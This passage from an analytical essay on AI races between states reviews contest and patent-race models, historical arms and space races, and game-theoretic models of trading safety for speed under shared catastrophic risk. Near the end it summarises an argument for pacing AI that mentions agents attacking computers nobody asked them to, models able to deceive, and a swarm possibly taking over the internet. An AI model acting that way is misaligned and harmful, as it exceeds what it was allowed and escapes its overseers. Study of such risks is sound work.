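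Most of that fall in effort comes from the higher cost. If the follower kept spending 25, it would get only 8.33 units of effort. The rest of the fall, from 8.33 to 6.25, is the discouragement effect, in which the follower cuts its spending from 25 to 18.75 because it is less likely to win. Export controls can therefore slow a rival's progress a great deal without much reducing its will to compete.

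A follower in this contest never quits entirely unless the leader can commit in advance to a large enough effort. Without that commitment, even a follower whose unit cost is 9 supplies 1 unit against the leader's 9 and has a 10 per cent chance of winning. The follower's best effort first rises with the leader's and then falls, as it does for Richardson's submissive state. When the follower's unit cost is 3, its best effort peaks at 8.33 units and reaches zero once the leader supplies 33.3. Committing to that effort would leave the leader with 66.7 of the prize after costs, instead of 56.25. However, once the follower has quit, the leader has reason to reduce its effort, so the commitment works only if the follower believes the leader would maintain its effort.

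A handicap is more discouraging if the side that makes the greater effort always wins. Each side must then vary its effort unpredictably, because its rival would supply slightly more than any fixed amount. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a unit of effort costs the leader 1 and the follower 3. The follower will never supply more than 33.3 units, because its costs would exceed the prize. The leader can therefore win for certain with 33.3 units and keep 66.7. In equilibrium, the leader must expect to gain as much from a tiny effort, so a tiny effort must win two-thirds of the time. It can win only when the follower stays out, so the follower must do so with probability two-thirds. The follower's average effort is 5.6 units, compared with 50 if its costs matched the leader's.

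All of this assumes that the loser only misses out on the prize. A state that expects its rival to dominate it has more to fear than that. The table uses the earlier contest, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and adds a loss of 200 for coming second.

| Who loses 200 by coming second | Follower's unit cost | Leader's effort | Follower's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
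| Neither | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Neither | 3 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| Both | 1 | 75 | 75 |
| Both | 3 | 56.25 | 18.75 |
| Only the follower | 3 | 25 | 25 |

If both sides face the loss, the difference between coming first and second rises from 100 to 300, which triples both sides' efforts. The handicap still cuts the follower's effort by three-quarters. If only the follower faces the loss, it works as hard as it would in an equal contest without the loss, because it has three times as much at stake and needs three times the resources for each unit of effort. A longer lead can therefore increase a rival's effort if it raises the harm from defeat by more than it reduces the rival's chance of winning.

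### Research races and the chance of overtaking

A contest of this kind has a single round, but a research race lasts for years, and each side can respond to the other's progress. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) asked when a small head start is enough to end such a race. In their first model, two firms seek the same patent, and a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with its experience. The patent would cover one firm's costs, but not both firms' costs if both stayed to the end.

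If one firm starts a day before the other, the later firm never starts at all. The early firm will always be the first to gain enough experience to make staying worthwhile even against a competitor. From then on it will not leave, so the later firm would have to drop out. The later firm knows this, so it has no reason to spend anything before then, even though it might have been lucky and made the discovery first.

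A head start deters a follower less if the follower can overtake. Fudenberg and colleagues show this with a two-stage race in which a follower that gets lucky and completes the first stage early can drive out the original leader. A follower can also catch up before the leader notices. In another of their models, each firm sees its rival's progress one period late and can take either one step per period or two steps at more than twice the cost. Suppose the prize is 100, a single step costs 8 and a double step costs 20, and the leader is one step from the end while the follower is two steps away. If the leader took a single step, the follower could tie by taking a double step, so in equilibrium the leader takes a double step 60 per cent of the time. The follower takes a double step 24 per cent of the time and otherwise gives up.

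In this model, a follower two or more steps behind always gives up, because a double step would still leave it behind and the leader would then see its progress. When rivals can see each other's progress sooner, a smaller lead is enough to end the race. In AI the delay may be long, because companies keep some models in-house. A trailing state can hope to surprise the leader, and the leader cannot be sure that its rival has stopped.

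In *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), John Vickers calculated how effort changes as a lead grows in a three-stage race. Greater effort tends to bring a breakthrough sooner, but luck still matters. If the prize is 100 and the cost of effort rises with the square of the effort, the two sides choose these rates of effort.

| Stages left for leader | Stages left for follower | Leader's effort | Follower's effort |
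|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 30.8 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 37.8 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

A follower stuck on its first stage cuts its effort by more than a third when the leader moves one stage ahead, and by more than three-quarters when the leader is two ahead. A follower two stages behind has about a 6 per cent chance of winning. If it completes a stage, both sides speed up sharply. Vickers also solved a tug-of-war model, in which a side wins by getting a certain number of steps ahead. The follower's effort in that model is half what it is when the sides are level if it is one step behind, an eighth at two steps and a sixty-fourth at three. Its effort is negligible by the third step, though it never stops completely.

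Harris and Vickers later published the same general result in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In their model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro found the same in a two-stage race in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987). In these models a large lead also lets the leader relax, so the follower's discouragement slows the whole race.

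Whether a lead makes a rival give up depends on more than its size. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) found that the winner of a race without luck also depends on how much each side values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it turns effort into progress. Vickers added a race in which one firm only wants to stop the other from winning. That firm can deter a rival even when the rival is closer to the finish, is more efficient and values the prize more. By the same logic, a trailing state that only wants to avoid being dominated may stay in a race that it would leave if it had to win.

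Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, considered what a follower gains by drawing level. If a technological leader earns 100, a firm behind it earns nothing and two level firms earn 40 each, the follower gains 40 by catching up and a level firm gains 60 by pulling ahead. If fiercer competition cuts the profits of level firms to 10 each, the follower gains only 10 and a level firm gains 90. Competition thus gives level firms more reason to innovate and followers less. As competition increases, innovation across the economy can first rise and then fall, because more industries end up with one firm ahead and a discouraged follower. They found this inverted U in the patents of 311 British firms between 1973 and 1994.

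"Competition" here means how little firms earn when they are level, not how far apart they are. For states, this implies that a follower's effort depends on how much it would gain by catching up. If parity in AI would cancel most of the American advantage, as it did in nuclear weapons, a long American lead will discourage China less than a similar lead would discourage a firm.

### What trailing firms do in practice

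Evidence from real firms gives the theory mixed support. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied computer disk-drive makers and found that firms trailing the leader innovated more, even after he accounted for technological opportunity, shortages of finance, and firms entering or leaving the industry. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites two other studies, from 1995 and 2004, in which challengers also had stronger incentives to innovate than firms defending a position. Weaker disk-drive makers also disappeared more slowly than a winner-take-all race would suggest.

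These results contradict the models in which the leader tries harder, but they do not show that falling behind makes a firm try harder. They compare followers with leaders, not with the same firms at parity, and a follower may out-innovate the leader because the leader has slowed down. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2011) uses data on disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998 to study one reason a leader might slow down. An established firm's new product takes sales from its old one, while a newcomer has no old sales to lose. This matters for AI companies with popular products, but much less for a government that wants a military advantage. *Is AI like disk drives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses whether the payoffs to AI firms resemble those in the disk-drive industry Lerner studied, where the maker of the densest drive could quickly take customers from its competitors.

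Drug research is a likely place to find racing, because the first firm to patent a drug can exclude the others. For *Racing to Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) obtained internal records of individual research programmes from ten large pharmaceutical companies. After allowing for scientific advances that attracted every firm at once, they found only a weak relationship between one firm's investment and its rivals'. A firm's existing expertise and the cost of changing course mattered more. These results fit a follower that is unaffected by the lead better than one that gives up or speeds up. A rival's discoveries also tended to make a firm's own research more productive, which gives a follower a reason to stay in.

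*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion and colleagues, 2018) reports two laboratory experiments in which the researchers could choose who fell behind, which they cannot do with records like these. Subjects acted as firms and paid for a chance to move up one technological step. The researchers varied how much two firms earned when they were level. When level firms earned less, subjects who were level invested more and those who were behind invested less, as the 2005 model predicts. The drop among those behind was larger when the game was due to end soon.

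The experiment is good evidence that followers respond to the value of catching up. It is weaker evidence about governments, because its subjects risked only small sums of money and faced no threat of conquest. The effect of the time horizon may still apply to states. A state expects to exist for decades, so it has longer to benefit from parity than a subject whose game is about to end, unless it believes the AI race will soon end for good.

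### Germany and the naval race

The Anglo-German naval race is a common example of a trailing state that gave up. From 1898 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of Germany's naval office, built a battle fleet that he hoped would deter Britain from war with Germany. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that outclassed every earlier one, and both countries began building the new type. Germany raised its building rate to four large warships a year in 1908, and Britain responded by ordering eight in a single year. In 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister for the navy, promised to keep 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany and to build two for every ship that Germany added to its existing plan.

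Germany's effort at sea then slackened. Tirpitz wanted to lay down three large ships every year, but the navy law of 1912 gave him only three extra ships over several years. In February 1913 he told a parliamentary committee that he could accept a ratio close to Churchill's. The German navy's budget fell from more than half the size of the army's in 1911 to about a third in 1913.

The British lead does not fully explain why Germany slowed its battleship building. Before Churchill announced his ratio, the 1908 law had already set the building rate to fall from four ships a year to two in 1912. Russia was also rebuilding its army after its defeat by Japan in 1905, and Germany needed soldiers to face Russia and France. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, and the generals could use that threat to argue against more battleships. The best evidence that the British lead discouraged Germany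 is that Tirpitz got fewer ships than he asked for while Britain was promising to outbuild him. But with the Russian army growing, Germany might have made the same choice even if the fleets had been equal.

Germany did not cut its overall arms spending. Its army laws of 1912 and 1913 brought a very large peacetime expansion, and the continental military budgets that Richardson plotted kept rising. Germany gave up the naval race, which it was losing, to compete harder on land. Britain's naval lead did not produce an agreement either. A state that knows it cannot win may still demand major concessions before it formally concedes. When the British war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912, the German government wanted a promise of British neutrality in a European war in return for limiting its fleet. Britain refused, and Germany later rejected Churchill's proposals for a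 pause in shipbuilding.

### The Soviet Moon programme

The race to the Moon had a clearer finish. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first person in 1961. In May 1961 President Kennedy set the United States the goal of landing someone on the Moon by the end of the decade. The Soviet government did not approve a programme for a crewed landing until August 1964, and its design bureaus competed for funding.

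As the Americans pulled ahead, Soviet leaders pressed for speed, calling in 1967 for a Moon landing in 1968. To save time and money, engineers never fired all 30 of the N1 Moon rocket's first-stage engines together on the ground. The N1 failed on its first flight in February 1969 and again that July, less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed. The Soviet Union took more risk as it fell behind, but it was also short of money, so it is hard to say how much of that risk was due to the American lead.

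The Soviet Union did eventually give up its crewed lunar goals, but at different times. After the American Apollo 8 crew orbited the Moon in December 1968, Soviet leaders lost interest in sending cosmonauts around it, and they never did so. The landing programme continued for almost five years after Apollo 11. Its engineers planned longer stays on the surface, which would have outdone the American visits, and launched two more N1 rockets, in 1971 and 1972, both of which failed. The government suspended the programme in 1974 and ended it in 1976.

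By then the Soviet Union had found a contest it could lead, having launched the first space station, Salyut 1, in April 1971. Soviet officials maintained for years that they had never been racing to the Moon. The American victory clearly made a Soviet landing less valuable, but the N1 rocket's failures were another reason to cancel the effort. If the rocket had worked, the Soviet Union might well have landed on the Moon after the Americans.

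Both cases suggest that a state gives up a particular project more readily than the rivalry itself. Losing the Moon race embarrassed the Soviet Union but did not threaten its survival. Germany could accept a smaller fleet because it expected its army to decide a European war. A Chinese government that came to regard advanced AI as the source of all military power would have no comparable alternative.

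### What a lead needs to halt a rival

A lead is most likely to make a rival give up when the rival cannot overtake by luck, surprise or copying. In Vickers's model of a race, a follower keeps trying while it has a chance. Even a lag of many months may not stop the trailing state if a new method could let it skip several steps. The rival must also be able to see how far behind it is. Estimates of the American lead in 2026 are short and conflicting, which gives Beijing little reason to think that the race is lost and some reason to think that it is close.

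The rival must also believe that the leader will keep going. If the rival knows that the leader wants to use part of its lead for safety, as Aschenbrenner recommends, it has a reason to wait for the leader to slow down. The leader could promise to speed up again whenever the rival gets closer, but the rival would have to believe the promise, and the leader would have to be able to detect that the rival was catching up.

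For a rival to give up, second place must be worth less than it costs. This was nearly true of the Moon race, because most of the prestige went to whoever landed first. It is not true of AI, because a model six months behind the best can still earn money, run factories and help an army. A lead can make China give up on being first, but China would still have good reasons to keep building. Anthropic's scenario, in which Chinese models continue to improve a year or two behind American ones, is therefore more plausible than one in which China stops.

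Finally, defeat must be bearable, and Aschenbrenner's argument has difficulty meeting this condition. He says that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would let its holder destroy a rival's military, including its nuclear weapons. If Beijing believes him, it has everything to lose by coming second, and the contest model implies that it should keep competing even at very poor odds. If Beijing does not believe him, a two-year lead will not convince it that it has lost. His proposed deal would make defeat less harmful, but China would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that, by his own account, would soon be strong enough to break it without serious consequences. Unless the United States could bind itself in a way that China could verify, the offer would become less credible as the American lead grew.

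## How a shared risk of disaster changes the trailing state's choice

In an ordinary contest, the loser only wastes its effort and misses the prize. A race to build powerful AI may also harm people on both sides, because a developer in a hurry can skip tests and release a system that it cannot control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely, so those who ignore safety may get there first. If so, a trailing state that cannot buy more chips can still gain ground by taking more risks with safety, but it may cause a disaster that hurts it more than losing the race would.

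### Trading safety for speed

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of a working AI and a 30 per cent chance of a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's AI works, so for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

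Suppose that both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the trailing team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would be worth almost 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3, so the trailing team has no reason to undercut. If the leader were more careful than that, undercutting would pay. The leader therefore chooses

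safety = gap / enmity,

or complete safety if the gap is larger than the enmity. If enmity is 1, the same leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3 and causes a disaster 70 per cent of the time. The trailing team never wins, but the leader cuts corners to keep it from trying.

Knowing the rival's position can make the race more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster in a race between two teams, each with a capability equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more capability matters relative to cutting corners.

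| Maximum capability | Enmity | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, so the winner takes large risks only when both teams are weak. When each team knows both capabilities, the leader takes large risks whenever the two are close, even if both are strong. Openness can therefore be more dangerous than secrecy, as the first row shows, but the last row shows that lower enmity can make secrecy the more dangerous of the two. In both rows, the teams are safest when they don't know either team's capability, because they can't tell whether they need to cut corners.

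Better measurement of the American lead could raise or lower the danger. Washington and Beijing would have more reason to hurry if they learned that the gap was two months than if they learned that it was eight months.

### What luck changes

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the higher score always wins, which makes a trailing team's position hopeless unless it undercuts the leader. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the trade-off between safety and speed but added luck. In their version, a side that is ahead by some amount after subtracting safety wins with probability

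1 / (1 + e^(−m × amount)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 6, an advantage of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning. As m grows without limit, the better score wins for certain, as in the earlier model. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then buys a larger chance of victory. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues present, with an enmity of 0.9, knowing both capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own if m is above about 6, and safer if m is lower.

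Luck gives the trailing state a real choice, since it can now win from behind. When both capabilities are known, its best safety level under these payoffs is

1 / (m × leader's chance of winning) + (1 − enmity) × leader's safety.

The first term falls as the leader's chance of winning rises. A state's carelessness can destroy its prize only if it wins, so a state that will probably lose risks little by being careless. Unless enmity is 1, the second term rises as the leader becomes safer, because the trailing state gains something if the leader's AI works. If m is 10, the two effects combine as follows.

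| Enmity | Trailing state's safety when level | Its safety when far behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A moderately hostile state becomes more careful as it falls behind, while one that sees defeat as being as bad as disaster becomes more reckless. The overall danger can still be low when the gap is very wide, because the leader can be careful without losing its lead and the reckless state almost never wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a similar result with a different model. In that model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

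The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues offer are less convincing than their mathematics. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping that the United States would think itself too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles faster. It was actually well ahead by 1961, with about 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that the Soviet Union had not proved its claims, so the Americans could not be sure that they had lost the race. By contrast, they argue that the United States hurried after the launch of the first Soviet satellite in October 1957 because the launch publicly demonstrated that the gap was small. But the satellite went up on a version of the Soviet intercontinental missile,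 so the two cases are hard to separate. In both cases the United States spent more and worked faster, but neither clearly shows that it accepted a greater risk of a disaster that would harm everyone.

### Racing or pausing

In these models the worst outcome is a disaster worth 0, and losing to a hated rival can be just as bad. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, allow a disaster to be much worse than defeat. They ask when a state would choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Each of two states either races or pauses, and four quantities determine the result:

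- The gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in capability, with 0 meaning that the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, is what a state loses by coming second. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, so if W is 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of disaster, C, is how bad it would be to lose control of superintelligence, compared with the value of a safe win. Both states get −C, whichever of them caused it.
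- The uncertainty, σ, is how much luck affects who wins. It is the inverse of decisiveness, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to an m of 10.

A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, while a state that races has a safety level s, which Roussel and colleagues set at 0.85. This means a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster. They chose 0.85 after looking at surveys of AI researchers, but those surveys were about AI in general, not about how much danger racing adds.

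The name "pausing" is misleading because a state that makes this safer choice can still win. It resembles a developer that works slowly and takes every precaution rather than stopping, and if it wins, its superintelligence is certain to be safe. When both states pause, they are still competing, and the leader is still more likely to win.

If both make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

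P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. If s is 0.85 and σ is 0.1, B is 1.5 and the odds rise about 4.5 times. A state with safety level s facing a rival with safety level r can expect to get

(its chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (its rival's chance) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C].

Comparing this payoff for racing and pausing gives the cost of disaster at which a state changes its mind. Let q be the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, which is 1 − P for the leader and P for the trailing state. If its rival pauses, the state pauses too when

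C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1.

If its rival races, it pauses anyway when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

Each condition gives one threshold for the leader and one for the trailing state, four in all. If W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, they simplify to 5.18q − 1 and 19.73q − 1.

| Gap | Leader pauses if rival pauses | Leader pauses if rival races | Trailing state pauses if rival pauses | Trailing state pauses if rival races |
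|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C above 1.59 | C above 8.86 | C above 1.59 | C above 8.86 |
| 0.2 | always | C above 1.35 | C above 3.56 | C above 16.38 |

Suppose first that the states are level. If C is below 1.59, each races whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of Preemption. Between 1.59 and 8.86, each prefers to do what the other does, so both pausing and both racing are equilibria. This is the world of Trust, because both would rather pause but each fears that the other will race. Above 8.86, in the world of Safe Harmony, each pauses even if it expects the other to race.

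At a gap of 0.2, the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. Both still race if C is below 1.35. Between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the trailing state races, as in the world of Subversion. Above 3.56, both pause. The trailing state would still race if the leader did and C were below 16.38, but the leader has no reason to race.

A lead therefore has opposite effects on the two sides. The leader becomes willing to pause at almost any cost of disaster, while the trailing state becomes less willing. The cost of disaster above which it will join a pausing leader rises from 1.59 when the two are level towards 4.18 as the gap grows. A wider lead removes the world of Trust, in which diplomacy might decide whether the two sides race or pause, and the outcome then depends on the trailing state's choice.

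A smaller prize for coming first makes pausing easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for two states that are level fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. More luck also lowers the thresholds, to 0.76 and 2.16 if σ rises to 0.2, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

The results are much more sensitive to how dangerous racing is. In this model, a state that gives up 0.15 of safety gains 0.15 of performance, but nobody knows the real trade-off. If racing gave the same boost with only a 1 per cent risk of disaster, two evenly matched states would both race if C were below about 38, and a state 0.2 behind would race against a pausing leader if C were below about 67. A government could therefore consider loss of control terrible and still race because it thinks the danger is remote.

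Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of such a disaster is growing. They cite American opinion polls, open letters signed by leading researchers, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. This is reasonable evidence of growing concern, mostly in the West, but it is little evidence of what the trailing state's government thinks, and the choice between Subversion and Safe Harmony depends on that government's opinion.

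### Why long odds do not stop the trailing state

If C is 2, a state level with a pausing rival gets 0.50 by pausing and 0.45 by racing, so it pauses. A state 0.2 behind gets 0.12 by pausing and 0.21 by racing, so it races, even though it would win only 38 per cent of the time.

The weaker state races because it risks causing a disaster only if it wins, and racing roughly triples its chance of winning, from 12 to 38 per cent. About two-thirds of its wins from racing are ones it would have missed by pausing. For a state level with its rival, racing raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. That state would have won most of those victories safely without racing, and racing exposes all of them to a 15 per cent risk of disaster.

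The opposite happens in a contest where competing uses up resources. There, a follower facing long odds withdraws because it can't recover those resources if it loses. In Roussel and colleagues' model, racing uses no additional money, chips or people. The next table shows how much the trailing state gains by racing against a pausing leader when C is 2 and a safe win is worth 1.

| Gap | Chance of winning if it pauses | Chance of winning if it races | Net gain from racing |
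|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 82% | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 62% | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 12% | 38% | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 18% | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 2% | 8% | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 3% | 0.01 |

The gain from racing is positive once the state is more than about 0.03 behind, but it is tiny when the gap is large. If racing also used resources worth 0.04, the state would pause when level with its rival, race at gaps of 0.1 to 0.3, and pause again at 0.4. Even a small expense restores the pattern in which a trailing state races when the lead is moderate but is discouraged when it is large.

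A real trailing state both spends money and takes risks to catch up. A larger training run costs a great deal, but skipping a month of safety tests saves money as well as time. A long lead may therefore discourage extra spending well before it discourages extra risk-taking. Observers who track only budgets and chips could mistake a reckless state for one that is giving up.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people who fall behind take more risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose each round between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The unsafe move also paid more immediately, but it raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version of the experiment. Players did not know exactly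 when the race would end. Those who were behind tended to choose the unsafe move more often than those who were ahead, and players were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so.

The evidence that falling behind mattered is weak. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether players were more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent instead of 60, and they found no difference. They then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants. In their fullest statistical model, the effect of being ahead was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when they left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, so the experiment cannot show how people respond when taking a risk endangers their rival too.

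### Whether a loser's haste can cause a disaster

Roussel and colleagues' argument that the trailing state stays in the race assumes that its haste does no harm if it loses. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, instead assumes that either country's haste harms both, whichever wins. Two identical countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to build AGI gets A and the second gets B, but if either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a chance x of being first, where x is less than one half.

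If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Accelerating is worth it if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so the left-hand side is 2. The table gives each country's payoff in two cases.

| Choices | Payoffs if c is 1 | Payoffs if c is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 each | 6 each |
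| One accelerates | 7 for it, 3 for the other | 5 for it, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

If c is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 5 instead of 6, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, each country prefers to match its rival's pace, so the two can settle on either the baseline or acceleration, as in the world of Trust. No value of c makes it worthwhile for a country to hold back alone, because once its rival has accelerated, it loses c whether or not it accelerates too. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a large enough C does make holding back alone worthwhile, because a careful state might still win and prevent the disaster.

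Abraham and colleagues did not include a lead, but adding one shows how much their assumption matters. At a gap of 0.5 in the previous table, haste raises the trailing state's chance of winning by only about two percentage points. With A at 10 and B at 2, that increase is worth less than 0.2. If c is 1 and the leader keeps to the baseline, the trailing state should too, because accelerating would bring the full cost of disaster on itself for almost no extra chance of winning. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the same state would race. Which result is more realistic depends on the kind of disaster. If only the first superintelligence can cause one, a distant follower endangers nobody until it wins. If a less advanced system could escape control or help someone make a biological weapon, a follower's haste is dangerous whether or not it wins.

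Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous when losers can cause disasters too, because each side's caution then protects everyone only partially and each therefore has less reason to be cautious. If the winner's and loser's safety count equally, enmity is 1, and neither side knows its own capability, each side chooses half the safety level it would choose if only the winner's safety counted, unless complete safety was already the best choice.

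In a repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' model, the countries choose a pace each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and slower development brings better returns in the meantime. In the example with c at 1, accelerating is worth 1 more than keeping to the baseline if AGI arrives in the current round. If the chance of that is 50 per cent, the baseline must bring at least 1 more in interim returns for mutual restraint to last. If the chance is 10 per cent, about 0.11 more is enough. The temptation to accelerate therefore grows as AGI gets closer, which is worrying for a trailing state's rivals. Each country can also threaten to accelerate forever if the other cheats, but only if it can detect cheating.

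Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. In Root's analysis, powerful new weapons, the possibility of a preemptive strike, and repeating the game all make the rivalry less stable, whereas Abraham and colleagues found that repeating the game can help. Root then adds risks such as misuse and loss of control, which build up over time and threaten both countries. These risks could make it worthwhile for them to cooperate in stopping the spread of dangerous AI.

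### When the cost of disaster cancels out

All of these models allow a sufficiently terrible disaster to make mutual restraint possible. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it makes no difference once a race is under way. Let V be the value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost of a disaster to each side, I the cost of deploying it, and S the share of the benefits that goes to whoever comes second. The first side to deploy gets

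(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the second gets

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The term (1 − π)D appears in both expected payoffs, so it cancels when a state compares going first with going second. Suppose V is 50, π is 0.8, I is 10 and S is 0. If D is 200, the first state to deploy can expect to lose 10 and the second to lose 40. If D is 1,000, they can expect to lose 170 and 200. Going first is better by 30 in both cases.

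A state prefers going first to going second if V is above I/[(1 − 2S)π], which is 12.5 in this example. But it expects to gain from deploying only if V is above [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π], which is 62.5 if D is 200 and 262.5 if D is 1,000. Between these two values, states deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and a worse disaster makes it larger.

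The algebra is correct, but it compares going first only with letting the rival deploy an equally dangerous system. It leaves out the possibility that neither deploys, which in the example would give each side 0 rather than a loss of 10 or 40. Tan defends this omission by pointing out that in a race already under way, each side expects the other to go ahead. The argument depends mostly on that expectation. In Abraham and colleagues' game, too, the loss from disaster cancels out when the rival has already chosen to accelerate, but not when the rival would hold back.

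Roussel and colleagues reach a different result because, in their model, a state can reduce the danger by holding back. If both states pause, there is no danger. If the rival races, a state that is level with it and pauses still has an 18 per cent chance of winning safely, which cuts the chance of disaster from 15 to about 12 per cent. That small reduction is worth the greater chance of defeat only if C is above 8.86. In Tan's basic model, waiting does not reduce the danger at all. The models differ in this assumption, not in how much states fear a disaster.

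Tan's assumption of equal safety is a particularly poor fit for a trailing state, which may be able to go first only by cutting corners. With S at 0, Tan also gives the advantage of going first when the two sides' systems differ in safety:

π(own) × V − I + D × [π(own) − π(rival)].

Suppose that V is 100 and I is 10, and that the trailing state's rushed system would be safe with probability 0.7 and the leader's with probability 0.9. The advantage of going first is then 60 − 0.2D, so the trailing state should let the leader go first if D is above 300. But if the trailing state believes that its own system is the safer one, with the two probabilities reversed, the advantage is 80 + 0.2D, and it has more reason to hurry the more it fears a disaster. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium". Warning a trailing government about the dangers of AI could therefore backfire if it thinks the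 leader's developers are the reckless ones.

Sharing the benefits would weaken the incentive to go first. With D at 200 in the earlier example, Tan's formula implies that guaranteeing the second side about 44 per cent of the benefits would keep both from deploying until AGI was worth the risk for the two sides combined. Monitoring each other's progress would also reduce the pressure to race in the early stages, because each side could see that the other was not ready. Near the end, however, a trailing state that saw the leader about to deploy might release its own unsafe system first. This danger is greatest when the gap is small, because the trailing state must have a system to release.

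## What the trailing state does when the leader slows down

A leading state that fears a shared disaster can slow down without waiting for its rival to agree. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on how the trailing state uses the extra time.

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for "pacing" AI, which means slowing its development enough for safety work to keep up. His argument about how far the United States can do this alone has four premises:

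1. AI is advancing faster than developers can make it safe. It increasingly helps to build its own successors, and in the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.
2. Extra time would be useful. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Today's models can do both, and he believes another year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger.
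3. A Chinese lead would be a grave danger in itself.
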